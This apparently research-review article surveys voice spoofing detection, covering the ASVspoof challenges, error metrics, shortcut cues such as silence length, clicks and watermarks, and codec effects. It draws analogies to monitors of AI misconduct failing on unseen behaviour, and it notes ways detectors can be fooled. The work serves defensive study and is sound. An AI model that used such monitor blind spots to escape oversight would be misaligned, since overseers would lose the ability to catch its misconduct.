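# Hard-to-fake invariants and generation artifacts in voice spoofing detection, and what they imply for monitoring AI

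## Voice spoofing, its detection and the two kinds of detector

Voice spoofing means passing off synthetic, converted, replayed or altered speech as speech that a particular person produced live. The target can be a human listener or a machine that checks identity by voice. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026) describe two well-known cases in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*. In 2019 a British energy company lost $243,000 to fraudsters who imitated the voice of its parent company's chief executive, and in 2024 robocalls imitating President Joe Biden's voice went out to voters during the US primaries. Listeners don't reliably detect fake speech. In one large experiment cited in the survey, they spotted it about 73% of the time; in another, they correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

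Researchers have therefore built two broad kinds of software detector. An artifact detector learns from labeled examples of genuine and fake speech, and often relies on traces that known synthesizers leave. A constraint-based detector tests for a property that real speech has because a human body produced it in a real room. Forgers change their tools constantly, so it matters which kind keeps working against tools that the detector's designers never saw.

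The same question arises for monitors, the systems that watch an AI model's actions, text or internal states for misconduct. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan point out in *Hodoscope* (2026) that existing monitors of AI agents look for failure modes people already know, and new misconduct may fall outside those categories. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found that fine-tuning monitors on known misbehavior helped mainly with similar misbehavior and did not reliably carry over to unseen strategies. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it paused internal access to a model built for long-running tasks after seeing new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. Speech researchers have a public record, going back to 2015, of detectors facing attacks that their builders had not seen. The analogy is imperfect, since a speech synthesizer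 cannot itself notice a detector and adapt to it, although the person running it can.

### Speaker verification and the attacks on it

Automatic speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. A user first enrolls by recording a few utterances. At each later attempt, the system scores how similar the new recording is to the enrolled ones and accepts the speaker if the score is high enough.

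Most of the evidence on spoofing comes from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges run by academic and industry researchers since 2015. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In logical access, a remote user calls a service such as a telephone bank on a device they choose, and the challenge assumes that an attacker can feed a digital signal straight into the line. In physical access, the microphone belongs to the system, for instance on a warehouse door, and the attacker has to play sound through the air. The recording may then carry evidence of the room and the loudspeaker, which is absent when the signal goes straight into the line.

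The simplest attack is replay, in which the attacker records the target speaker and plays the recording to the system. It needs no expertise and only consumer equipment. Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues (2019), in *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances*, cite an early test that played strings of recorded digits to one verifier. Its false acceptance rate rose from 1% to 89% for male voices and from 5% to 100% for female voices.

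Text-to-speech generates speech in the target's voice from written text. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2025) divides a typical system into three parts. A text encoder works out pronunciation and rhythm, an acoustic decoder predicts how the sound's frequencies change over time, and a vocoder turns that prediction into a waveform. Some systems learn a new voice by fine-tuning on recordings of the target. Others avoid retraining by conditioning the synthesizer on a short numerical summary of the voice, which a separate network can extract from a few seconds of speech.

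Unit selection is an older form of text-to-speech that cuts recordings of the real speaker into small pieces, picks the pieces that fit the new text and splices them together. Each piece is real human speech, so any evidence of forgery must be mostly at the joins and in the melody and timing of the whole utterance.

Voice conversion starts from a recording of somebody else. It keeps the words and replaces the voice with the target's.

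An attacker can also add adversarial alteration to any of these. This means making small changes to the fake speech to raise the error rate of a particular detector or verifier. The ASVspoof 5 database uses two filters that do this: Malafide, which mainly targets the spoofing detector, and Malacopula, which targets the speaker verifier. The attacker trains the filter on feedback from a detector or verifier they can access, and hopes it also fools the one the defender uses.

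Replay devices and synthesizers leave physical or digital traces, but a human mimic is a live person producing natural speech. In their review, Sahidullah and colleagues found no prior work on countermeasures against mimicry, and the ASVspoof databases do not include it.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A spoofing detector, which the field's papers call a countermeasure, assigns each recording a single number. Higher means more likely genuine. In the classical construction, the developer fits one statistical model to genuine speech and another to fakes, and the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods:

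score = log p(recording | genuine) − log p(recording | fake)

A score of 0 means that both models explain the recording equally well. Someone must then choose a threshold, and any threshold allows two kinds of error. In the challenge papers, rejecting a genuine recording is a "miss" and accepting a fake is a "false alarm". People who build monitors for misconduct usually use these terms the other way round.

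Suppose a detector scores five genuine recordings at 3.1, 2.4, 1.6, 0.9 and −0.8, and five fakes at 1.2, −0.3, −1.1, −1.9 and −2.7. The system accepts any recording that scores above a threshold.

| Threshold | Genuine speech rejected | Fakes accepted | Detection cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.58 |
| −0.64 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.78 |
| −1 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |

At a threshold of 0 both error rates are 20%, so the detector's equal error rate (EER) is 20%. A detector that guesses at random has an EER of 50%.

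The last column shows the detection cost function (DCF), a weighted sum of the two error rates. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, put the cost of rejecting a genuine recording at 1 and the cost of accepting a fake at 10, and assumed that 5% of recordings are fake. Accepting a fake is then ten times as costly, but genuine recordings are nineteen times as common, which gives a weight of 19/10:

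DCF = 1.9 × (share of genuine speech rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

Without a detector, the system accepts every recording and the cost is 1. A detector with a cost above 1 is worse than having no detector.

The minimum cost, minDCF, uses the threshold that turns out best in hindsight. In the example, that threshold is −1 and the cost is 0.40. The actual cost, actDCF, uses a threshold fixed in advance at −log 1.9, or about −0.64, which is the right threshold if the scores are log-likelihood ratios. The actual cost in the example is 0.78, nearly twice the minimum, although the detector and its ranking of the ten recordings are the same. The difference comes from poor calibration, which a developer can often fix by rescaling the scores, whereas poor separation between genuine speech and fakes is much harder to fix.

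ASVspoof ranked stand-alone detectors by EER until its latest edition. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for dropping it as the main measure: a deployed system has to set its threshold beforehand, and the two kinds of error are not equally important. *ASVspoof 2021* (Delgado, Evans and colleagues, 2021) had already acknowledged that international standards for biometric testing deprecate the EER. However, most older results are reported only as EERs, so any comparison across the years has to rely on them.

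A detector's reported error also depends on how the organizers combine results across attacks. In 2015 they computed an EER for each attack and averaged them, which in effect lets the threshold change from attack to attack, something no deployed system can do. In 2017 they used a stricter test, pooling all the trials under one threshold. An average can also hide a detector's poor performance on some attacks. Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues (2015) warned in *ASVspoof 2015* that fraudsters will probably concentrate on whichever attack works best, so the error on the most effective attacks may be more informative than the mean.

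### How the ASVspoof challenges test for unseen attacks

Before 2015, most researchers trained their detectors on the same spoofing method they tested them against. Wu and colleagues thought this did not reflect real use, where nobody knows the attack in advance, so they designed the first challenge to prevent it.

The organizers split the data into three parts. Participants train their detectors on a labeled training set and tune them on a labeled development set. They then score every recording in an unlabeled evaluation set and send the scores back. No speaker appears in more than one part, so a detector cannot succeed by memorizing voices. The evaluation set also contains attacks that are absent from the training data. In 2015 five attack algorithms appeared in all three parts and five more only in the evaluation set. In 2019 the training and development sets shared six algorithms, while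 the evaluation set had thirteen, of which eleven were new. The organizers withheld the description of the database until the evaluation was over. ASVspoof 5 used different algorithms in each part, with eight for training, eight for development and sixteen for evaluation.

The "unseen" attacks in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set are not all equally new. Two of the sixteen are development attacks with a Malafide filter added, and another is a development attack with a new vocoder. All eight training attacks use the HiFi-GAN vocoder, and so do six of the nine evaluation attacks that involve no adversarial filter. A detector that had learned only the marks of HiFi-GAN could therefore do well on attacks that count as new. Good results on this evaluation set show that a detector can handle new combinations of parts, some of them familiar, but they are weaker evidence that it can handle a synthesizer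 built on a different principle.

The organizers also control which data participants may train on. In ASVspoof 5, the closed condition allowed only the challenge's own training data. The open condition also allowed large speech models pretrained on outside recordings, as long as those recordings did not overlap with the evaluation data. Results from the two conditions are not directly comparable, because the pretrained models have been trained on far more genuine speech. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) addresses a similar problem with AI monitors. Off-the-shelf monitors have been trained on vast safety datasets, which makes it hard to tell what is new to them, so the study trains its own monitors on a restricted dataset.

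ASVspoof has had five editions. ASVspoof 2015 covered text-to-speech and voice conversion. ASVspoof 2017 covered replay, using phone recordings that contributors played back and re-recorded on many devices in many rooms. ASVspoof 2019 covered all three types of attack, in separate logical and physical access tasks, and added neural synthesizers. ASVspoof 2021 used speech sent through real telephone networks and speech replayed in real rooms, and added a task with compressed audio of the kind that circulates online. ASVspoof 5, which ran in 2024, replaced studio recordings of about 100 speakers with home recordings of almost 2,000, and included adversarial attacks for the first time.

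### Artifacts and invariants

A generation artifact is a trace that a particular tool leaves in the signal it makes or processes. An invariant is a property that genuine samples have because of how they come about, and that is hard for a forger to reproduce. These two kinds of evidence do not correspond exactly to the two kinds of detector. An artifact detector can use any difference between its genuine and fake examples, which may be an invariant or an accident of the dataset. The ASVspoof 5 organizers took steps to even out loudness peaks, overall length and the silence at either end of a recording, because such differences had let detectors take shortcuts in earlier databases. A constraint-based detector measures a property that its designers chose beforehand, so a poor choice limits how well it can work.

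To judge that choice, it helps to ask whether every genuine sample has the property, how hard it is to forge, and whether a detector can measure it reliably.

One very simple candidate for a hard-to-fake invariant is that a living speaker never produces exactly the same signal twice. A system can store past attempts and reject any new one that matches too closely, and every genuine attempt will pass. An attacker who has a single recording and no means of altering it will find this variation hard to fake, but one with a synthesizer can easily generate a fresh utterance each time. The system also needs an archive that keeps growing, and the archive will not contain recordings the attacker made elsewhere. The property is a real invariant, but it helps only against a narrow class of replay attacks.

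The speaker's anatomy is a more ambitious candidate for a hard-to-fake invariant. The length of the vocal folds and the shape of the throat and mouth constrain the sounds any person can make. Sun and colleagues argue that synthesizers drift toward the anatomy of an average speaker and lose individual traits because they train to minimize average error. If so, those traits are harder to forge. But a synthesizer trained on enough human speech may reproduce the acoustic effects of anatomy without modeling the throat itself, and only experiments can show how closely.

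The requirement that every genuine sample have the property is easier to violate than it looks. The glossary of the 2021 challenge defines genuine speech as an unmodified recording of a live human. But Liu, Wang and colleagues report in *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) that the "genuine" samples in that year's replay task were studio recordings that the organizers played through a high-quality loudspeaker. A detector that flagged every loudspeaker would have rejected all of them. It would have looked useless on the challenge data, but that result would tell us little about its value in actual use, where genuine speech comes from live people.

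Telephone lines can remove the properties a detector is meant to measure. Several of the 2021 test conditions used speech sampled 8,000 times a second, which removes everything above 4,000 hertz. Any property found only above that limit is lost from both genuine and forged speech.

An attacker can also avoid having to forge the voice at all. Kinnunen, Sahidullah and colleagues, in *The ASVspoof 2017 Challenge*, note that if an attacker injects an exact digital copy of a genuine recording behind the microphone, no method can tell it from the original by its sound. The copy has every invariant of the voice because the voice is real. Protection then has to come from something other than the sound, such as control of the microphone or a prompt the speaker could not have anticipated. A human mimic poses a related problem, because the mimic also has a vocal tract and passes any test that checks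 only whether a human is speaking.

Artifacts are often easy to measure, given enough examples of the tool's output, which largely explains why detectors rely on them. Genuine speech usually lacks them, but ASVspoof 5 passed some genuine recordings through a neural compression tool, which can leave artifacts of its own. An attacker can remove the artifacts of one vocoder by switching to another, even without knowing that a detector uses them. Some properties fall between invariants and artifacts. They are awkward to forge with current tools, but could stop being useful as invariants as synthesis improves.

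### Two meanings of "outlast"

One detector may outlast another in the sense that it loses less accuracy when new attacks arrive, or in the sense that it makes fewer errors on those attacks. Two entries in the 2015 challenge rank in opposite order under these two meanings. System A, the overall winner, had an average EER of 0.408% on the five known attacks and 2.013% on the five unseen ones. System P, which came last, had 21.206% and 21.831%. P outlasted A in the first sense, because its EER rose by about 0.6 percentage points while A's rose by about 1.6, a fivefold increase. But A's EER on the unseen attacks was still less than a tenth of P's.

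Anyone choosing a detector to guard a bank would take system A. The size of the loss still matters because it shows how well test results on known attacks predict performance on new ones. An operator who cannot collect samples of future attacks has little besides those test results to go on. The same is true of anyone monitoring an AI system for misconduct it has not yet shown. A claim that constraint-based detectors "generalize better" can be true in one sense and false in the other, so it needs both numbers to support it.

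## What detectors trained on fakes learn

A detector's test results on known attacks are a good guide to how it will do on new ones only if it has learned something about how fakes are made. Detectors often learn other cues instead, such as the length of the silence before the speaker begins.

### From waveform to score

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure readings, usually 16,000 per second in this field. Older detectors first cut the list into overlapping frames, each a few hundredths of a second long. They calculate each frame's spectrum, the energy at each frequency, and condense it into a few dozen numbers called features. A classifier then turns the features into a score.

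In the early systems the classifier was a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a large set of frames as a blend of bell-shaped clusters. The probability density it gives to a new frame x is

p(x) = w₁N₁(x) + w₂N₂(x) + … + w_K N_K(x)

Each N is a multidimensional bell curve with its own center and spread, and the weights w add up to 1. Chettri, Benetos and Sturm (2020), in *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems*, used 512 such curves and 60 features per frame. With one mixture for each class, the score is the familiar log-likelihood ratio, now averaged over the T frames of the recording:

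score = (1/T) × Σ [log p(xₜ | genuine) − log p(xₜ | fake)]

The average doesn't depend on the order of the frames, and a single frame's contribution has no limit. If 296 frames of a fake contribute −0.5 each and the other four contribute +500 each, the average is about +6.2 and the detector accepts the fake.

Something close to this happened with the first release of the ASVspoof 2017 replay data, where some genuine recordings began with digital zeros and the replayed ones did not. Chettri and Sturm, in *A Deeper Look At Gaussian Mixture Model Based Anti-Spoofing Systems*, found four frames near the start of one genuine file that were extremely improbable under the model of fakes. When they added those frames to every test file, the EER of their best detector rose from 14.82% to 44.44%. The EER of a detector that used different features rose only from 17.78% to 18.71%. The organizers later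 released a corrected version.

RawNet2 learns its features from the raw waveform instead of using hand-designed ones. It passes about four seconds of audio through stacks of convolutional layers, which are banks of small filters that slide along the signal. Training sets the filters and the classifier together. AASIST uses a similar waveform front end and adds graph attention, which treats frequency bands and stretches of time as points in a graph and learns how much weight to give the relations between them. It can therefore combine an oddity in one frequency band with an oddity at one moment. Both systems served as baselines in ASVspoof 5, and many newer detectors keep AASIST's classifier but replace its front end with a self-supervised speech model.

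### Why any difference between the classes will do

Training adjusts a network to reduce a loss. If the detector gives a recording the probability p of being genuine, the usual loss is −log p when the recording is genuine and −log(1 − p) when it is fake. This loss depends only on p and the label, so a detector can lower it by picking up a flaw in the synthesized vowels or, just as well, by picking up that the fakes are shorter. Researchers call relying on a cue like length shortcut learning, because the network learns a rule that works on the benchmark but fails once an accidental correlation disappears. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) cites an example from image recognition, a dataset in which every picture of a horse carried the same watermark.

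Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, planted a shortcut of this kind. They trained two AASIST detectors on the ASVspoof 2019 data under identical settings. They trained one on the original recordings. For the other, they added an inaudible watermark called PerTh to every fake in the training set but not to the genuine speech. The setup is realistic because some speech generators add PerTh by default so that people can identify their output. The table gives each detector's EER on the same evaluation set, with the watermark in different places.

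| Evaluation recordings | Trained on ordinary fakes | Trained on watermarked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fakes watermarked | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| No watermarks | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Only the genuine speech watermarked | 16.4% | 74.6% |

The detector trained on watermarked fakes appears nearly perfect when the fakes carry the watermark, but does worse than chance when genuine speech carries it instead. At a fixed threshold, it flagged 58% of watermarked genuine recordings as fake, compared with 0.3% for the other detector. Relying on the watermark also seems to have kept it from learning as much about synthesis. On In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake clips of public figures from the internet that lack the watermark, its EER was 27.4%, compared with 18.7% for the other detector.

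Müller and Debus fixed this by adding a copy of the whole training set with the watermark on every recording, genuine and fake, so that the watermark no longer predicted the label. The EER without watermarks fell back to 14.4%, and to 17.4% on In-the-Wild. This fix only works for shortcuts the developer already knows about.

Watermarking 100 genuine English clips raised the number that a commercial detector flagged from 4 to 13. The vendor confirmed that the detector's training data contained a lot of speech from generators that add the PerTh watermark by default. The detector still caught nearly all the fakes after their watermarks were removed. It had been trained on far more varied data than ASVspoof 2019 and had apparently learned real signs of synthesis as well as the watermark shortcut. A shortcut of this kind can therefore harm innocent speakers without showing up in the detection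 rate for fakes.

### The length of a silence

The ASVspoof 2019 database contained an unintended shortcut, because detectors could use the silence around speech to tell genuine recordings from fakes. Developers of text-to-speech systems usually trim silence from their training recordings, since pauses of arbitrary length make training harder, so the finished systems begin speaking almost at once. The genuine recordings in the database kept the silence before and after the speech.

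Müller and colleagues trained a small network on only the duration of the silence at the start of each recording. It reached an EER of 15.1% on the evaluation set without any information about the voice. Three larger networks that analyzed the spectrum had EERs between 5.9% and 8.3% on the full recordings, but none got below 19% when the team trimmed the silence or used random 2.4-second excerpts, which did not reliably include the opening silence. Trimming the silence in training raised RawNet2's EER from 3.6% to 15.5%. One network trained on the full recordings went from 7.35% to 35.32% when the team trimmed only the evaluation set.

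For one of the three, a convolutional network, trimming the silence raised the EER only from 0.15% to 0.68% on the development set, which contains the same six attacks as the training set. On the evaluation set, where most attacks are new, the EER rose from 7.48% to 26.27%. These results suggest that the network could still recognize familiar synthesizers by other traces, but that much of its apparent ability to recognize unfamiliar ones had come from the silence.

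Trimming silence, though, removes both its content and its length. The content includes faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which may be hard to synthesize, so a detector can reasonably use them. The length is easy to fake, since anyone can add a second of silence to a file. The single-number network used only the length, and its results show that length carried a great deal of information. They do not show how much of the larger networks' loss in performance came from removing the length and how much from removing the content.

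### Clicks and dialing tones in the replay data

Replay attacks use real recordings of the target, so they contain no traces of a synthesizer. Detectors trained on them should learn the marks of the loudspeaker, the second microphone and the room. Chettri and colleagues checked all 3,014 training recordings in the corrected version of ASVspoof 2017 and found other differences between the genuine and replayed ones. About 36% of the genuine recordings began with a click, compared with 2.5% of the replayed ones. About 46% of the replayed recordings, and none of the genuine ones, had a telephone dialing tone near the start. The people who made the replays had joined many utterances into one long file, with tones marking the boundaries, and some of the tones remained after the file was cut into separate recordings.

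To find out which of these differences five trained detectors relied on, Chettri and colleagues altered the test files and checked whether the detectors' decisions changed. When they cut the dialing tones out of fakes that the detectors had caught, at most 2.2% of the decisions flipped. The detectors hardly used the tone even though it appeared in only one class, perhaps because replaying leaves stronger marks. Listing the differences between the classes is therefore not enough to show what a detector has learned.

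The clicks did affect the detectors' decisions. Cutting the first tenth of a second from genuine evaluation recordings with clicks made a deep convolutional network reject 23% of those it had previously accepted, and the Gaussian mixture detector reject 11%. Pasting one click from a genuine training file onto the start of the fakes raised the share of fakes accepted by 41 percentage points for the deep network and 48 for the Gaussian mixture. A short burst of white noise raised it by 56 points for a smaller network, so an attacker would not need the original click. These experiments altered the digital files, but a real replay attacker would have to play the click through a loudspeaker, which might change it enough to weaken the effect.

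The team then retrained the detectors on recordings trimmed to begin and end with the speech. On test recordings trimmed the same way, the deep network's EER rose from 10.7% to 14.6%, and the Gaussian mixture's rose from 13.7% to 18.3%. But retraining made them harder to fool. With the click pasted on, the retrained deep network had an EER of 18.0%, compared with 36.2% for the original. Choosing between the two versions by benchmark score would therefore have favored the one more vulnerable to the click.

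### Speech with the pauses removed

The ASVspoof organizers knew of these problems by 2021 and tested for them in that year's challenge. Without telling the participants, they included a subset of recordings with the non-speech parts removed by an automatic speech detector. Liu and colleagues report that the ten leading systems in the logical access task did substantially worse on this subset, especially against text-to-speech. Voice conversion keeps the timing of its source recording, including the pauses, so pause length is less useful for detecting it.

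Replay detectors also got worse, although playing a recording through a loudspeaker does not change the length of its pauses. These detectors were probably using the content of the pauses, such as room noise, which is more legitimate evidence than their length.

The organizers also tested how well the share of non-speech in a recording could detect fakes by itself. It had an EER of 25.0% within the data taken from ASVspoof 2019, and 9.2% when the genuine speech came from that source and the fakes came from two voice conversion contests. But it also distinguished genuine ASVspoof recordings from genuine recordings in the two contests, with EERs of 11.9% and 14.0%. A detector trained only on ASVspoof speech could easily learn to treat long pauses as a sign of genuine speech, and would then reject real people whose recordings have shorter pauses. The organizers suspect that this partly explains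 why the leading detectors gave such low scores to genuine speech from the contests.

### What current detectors attend to

Newer detectors start from self-supervised speech models and train on the larger ASVspoof 5 database, whose organizers evened out the silences. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová et al., 2026) compares three of these detectors, which use the same pretrained model, WavLM, with different classifiers on top. Their EERs are similar, at 4.06% with AASIST, 5.26% with CA-MHFA and 3.98% with SLS.

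The team used integrated gradients to find which moments in a recording contribute most to the detector's score. The method starts from the detector's average internal representation of genuine speech and moves in small steps toward its representation of the recording. At each step, it measures how much every element affects the score. Adding up these effects gives each moment's share of the score. Three researchers then listened to 100 recordings and labeled the moments with the largest shares.

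The three detectors often caught the same fake for different reasons. AASIST responded mostly to background and silence, including unusually clean silence. CA-MHFA responded to short stretches inside words, especially "s" sounds and other consonants. SLS responded to word endings, abrupt cuts and missing frequency bands.

Labels like these depend on human judgment, so the team also tested them by masking. They replaced most of the internal representation of every non-speech frame with the average for genuine silence and kept the decision threshold where it was. AASIST then accepted 99.99% of the fakes, SLS 47% and CA-MHFA 5.5%. But AASIST's EER rose only from 4.06% to 5.08%, because the masking raised nearly all its scores and left the ranking of genuine and fake recordings mostly intact. A new threshold would have restored most of its performance. The masking also took place inside the network,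 where an attacker cannot directly change anything.

Masking the loudest speech sounds hurt AASIST's ranking much more, raising its EER to 17.81%. Staněk and colleagues think the detector was reacting to an unnatural edit, but a detector that treated the edit as a sign of forgery should have accepted fewer fakes, and the share AASIST accepted rose to 22%. It seems more likely that AASIST also draws evidence from the speech itself.

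Natural breathing was one of the few cues that had the same effect on all three detectors, making each more likely to classify speech as genuine. These artifact detectors learned something close to an invariant from labeled examples, although they misclassified fakes with convincing breaths.

Dao, Matrouf and Evans (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection*, examined another possible shortcut, the identity of speakers in the training data. They added a second classifier to identify the speaker and reversed its training signal so that the shared features became less useful for telling speakers apart. Average EER across four test sets fell from 7.41% to 6.13%. But a version trained to keep the speaker information also improved, to 6.53%, and the identity-suppressing version started from that trained network. Some of its gain may come from the additional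 training, so the evidence that speaker identity is a harmful shortcut is fairly weak.

What a detector learns also depends on which fakes it trains on. In *Not All Attacks Are Learned Equally in Speech Deepfake Detection*, Singh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) removed two of the four text-to-speech attacks from the ASVspoof 2019 training set at a time. Every attack has the same number of recordings, so the amount of training data was the same whichever two they removed.

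| Attacks left out of training | RawNet2 | AASIST | Self-supervised detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 and A3 | 4.6% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| A1 and A4 | 24.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |

All the fakes carry the same label, but the EERs on the evaluation attacks, most of which are not in the training data, depended heavily on whether training included A1 and A4. Even the self-supervised detector, which had the lowest error when trained on everything, did much worse without them. These two attacks may share synthesis methods with many of the evaluation attacks. They may also carry the silence cue most clearly, since this is the same database that Müller and colleagues examined. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

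### Neural codecs and the definition of a fake

The shortcuts described so far are accidents of how people collected or labeled the data, and better data can remove them. Neural codecs are a harder problem because they affect traces that come from synthesis itself.

A codec compresses audio for storage or transmission and reconstructs it for playback. Conventional codecs such as MP3 do this with fixed signal processing. In a neural codec such as Encodec, one network turns the sound into a compact code and another generates a new waveform from the code. The second network does much the same job as the vocoder in a speech synthesizer, and it can leave similar traces. If Encodec compresses a recording of a real person, the words, voice and timing are theirs, but a neural network has produced the waveform that reaches the detector.

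Even conventional compression causes errors in current detectors. Staněk and colleagues found that most of their three detectors' high-confidence errors involved heavily compressed audio, and that the detectors treated compression in genuine speech as a sign of synthesis. When the team narrowed the gap between loud and quiet sounds, as lossy compression tends to do, the detectors rejected 8–12% of genuine recordings, up from 4–5%.

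The ASVspoof 5 organizers passed some of the genuine and fake recordings in the evaluation set through codecs, and those passed through Encodec were among the hardest to classify. In the closed condition, the best entry had a minDCF of 0.35 on these recordings and the next best 0.55, on a scale where a system without any detector scores 1. The organizers' description of the winning entry gives no obvious reason for its lead. The other four entries in the top five all used codecs to vary their training data, but the winner did not list them. In the open condition, where most leading teams used self-supervised models, the top three entries scored below 0.2 and the median for the better half of entries was 0.26. Pretraining on large amounts of speech evidently helps a great deal, but Encodec remained harder than most other forms of compression.

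In response, some participants questioned the definition of a spoofed recording. The challenge counts a recording as spoofed if text-to-speech or voice conversion produced it, so genuine speech processed with Encodec still counts as genuine. Wang and colleagues concede that the distinction is narrowing. They write that vocoder traces alone may no longer reliably indicate forgery, that neural speech enhancement could leave similar traces in genuine recordings, and that the definition of a spoof will have to evolve.

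A detector of vocoder traces tests whether a neural network generated the waveform, while a bank wants to know whether its customer is speaking. For years these two questions nearly always had the same answer, but the answers will differ more often if phones and calling software adopt neural codecs. Developers could respond as Müller and Debus did with the watermark, by putting codec traces into both classes during training. This had almost no downside with the watermark, because the mark had no connection to how the fakes were made. Vocoder traces do have such a connection, so a detector that learns to disregard them loses evidence that still catches many fakes.

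## How artifact detectors fared against new attacks, 2015 to 2026

In the first ASVspoof challenge, detectors did much worse on attacks missing from their training data, but a single attack caused nearly all of the drop. In later challenges, detectors also failed when the recording conditions were unfamiliar or when the genuine speech came from a source they had not trained on.

### One attack in 2015

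Sixteen teams submitted 43 entries to the 2015 challenge. All the teams trained their main entries on the same set of genuine speech and five known attacks, labeled S1 to S5. Sahidullah and colleagues list the average EERs of the five best main entries.

| System | Known attacks (S1–S5) | Unseen attacks (S6–S10) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.408% | 2.013% |
| B | 0.008% | 3.922% |
| C | 0.058% | 4.998% |
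| D | 0.003% | 5.231% |
| E | 0.041% | 5.347% |

System A won because it did best on the unseen attacks, although it had the highest error of the five on the known ones. Anyone choosing by results on known attacks would have picked D.

The averages for unseen attacks combine very different results for S6 to S9, which were voice conversion systems, and S10, which used unit selection with MaryTTS, an open-source text-to-speech program. Hanilçi, Kinnunen and colleagues (2016) reported results for each attack separately in *Spoofing Detection Goes Noisy*. They trained Gaussian mixture detectors on the challenge's training set, using several kinds of features. Of the four in the table, two describe how much energy the sound has at each frequency, and two describe its phase, meaning how its component waves line up in time.

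| Features | Known attacks | S6–S9 | S10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, on a scale based on human hearing (MFCC) | 0.85% | 0.63% | 27.34% |
| Energy, in equal frequency bands (SCMC) | 0.38% | 0.21% | 29.92% |
| Phase relative to the voice's pitch (RPS) | 0.05% | 0.73% | 45.18% |
| Phase, as group delay (MGD) | 1.23% | 2.34% | 24.32% |

With the first set of features, the detector did slightly better on S6 to S9 than on the attacks it had trained on. Its average EER over all five unseen attacks was about 6%, and S10 accounted for more than nine-tenths of that. The detector therefore had no general problem with new attacks, but it failed badly on S10. Hanilçi and colleagues left S10 out of their averages for this reason.

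They suggest that the vocoder explains the difference. Most of the other attacks, known and unseen, used a vocoder called STRAIGHT, while S10 used none because it joined pieces of recorded speech. A detector that had learned the marks of STRAIGHT would find them in most of the new attacks but not in S10. The results for the RPS features fit this explanation. These features gave the lowest error of the four on S7 and S9 and near-perfect results on known attacks, but were close to chance on S10, whose pieces keep the phase of natural speech.

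S10, the attack that detectors were worst at catching, also raised the speaker verifier's error rate the most. Wu and colleagues found that it raised the EER of a standard verifier from 2.08% to 44.20%, while S2, the weakest of the ten attacks against the verifier, raised it only to 3.11%.

Researchers later reduced the error on S10. Sahidullah and colleagues cite a neural network that used features with finer frequency resolution at low frequencies and finer time resolution at high ones. Its EER was 0.255% on S10 and 0.045% on average over all ten attacks, so S10 still contributed more than half of the remaining error. By then the challenge was over and its labels were public, so the network's designers, unlike the 2015 entrants, knew which attack had defeated earlier detectors and could choose their methods accordingly. Their result shows that S10 left detectable traces, but it is weaker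 evidence that the same detector would catch another unfamiliar attack.

### The hardest attack of 2019

The 2019 challenge introduced neural synthesizers, and a single attack again stood out. The organizers ranked entries by a tandem cost, which counts the errors of a spoofing detector and a speaker verifier working together. A cost of 1 means the detector is no better than accepting or rejecting every recording. Even with a perfect detector, the cost stays above zero because the verifier makes its own errors.

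Every leading entry in the logical access task did worst against A17, a voice conversion system that modifies the source speaker's waveform directly. The table shows some of Wang and colleagues' results. All these systems learned only from the 2019 training data. An ensemble combines the scores of several detectors.

| System | EER, all attacks | Tandem cost, all attacks | Tandem cost, A17 |
|---|---|---|---|
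| Winning ensemble | 0.22% | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Second-placed ensemble | 1.86% | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Best single detector | 5.06% | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Third-best single detector | 7.01% | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Better of the two baselines | 8.09% | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Perfect detector | 0% | 0.06 | 0.42 |

The winner's cost on A17 was more than six times its overall cost, but nearly all of it came from the verifier. Even a perfect detector would have had a cost of 0.42 on this attack. Other systems did have trouble detecting A17. The best single detector was almost useless against it, and the third-best was completely useless. The baseline, an old-fashioned Gaussian mixture detector, beat all five leading single detectors on A17 despite having a higher overall error. A team that replaced the baseline with the best single detector would have improved its average performance but become more vulnerable to A17.

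The organizers also grouped the attacks by how new they were. Known attacks appeared in the training data, varied attacks shared either the acoustic model or the waveform generator with a known attack, and unknown attacks shared neither. The five leading ensembles did about as well on unknown attacks as on known ones, and sometimes better, but their results on varied attacks ranged widely.

Wang and colleagues found this surprising, since a partly familiar attack ought to be easier to detect than an entirely new one. They suggest that detectors may overfit to known attacks so closely that a small change to an attack defeats them. But A17 belongs to the varied group and accounts for most of the difference, so one unusual attack may explain the result. They also note that the unknown attacks may have left traces similar to those of known attacks. The number of new components in an attack is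 evidently a poor predictor of how hard it will be to detect.

The winner's ensemble combined seven detectors that analyzed the sound at different resolutions and used three types of neural network. The same team's single detector did not make the top five. Combining varied detectors worked very well on these attacks, but the test recordings came from the same studio collection as the training recordings, so the 2019 results could not show what would happen when the recording conditions changed as well as the attacks.

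### New rooms, new loudspeakers and noise

The 2017 challenge tested whether replay detectors could cope with unfamiliar rooms and equipment. Its training set contained three combinations of room, loudspeaker and recording device, its development set ten, and its evaluation set nearly sixty. Of the 49 main entries, the best had an EER of 6.73%, the second-best 12.34%, and the tenth above 20%. The winner combined three detectors and used only the training set, yet it did better than the third- and fourth-place entries, which combined 18 and 12 detectors and also trained on the development set.

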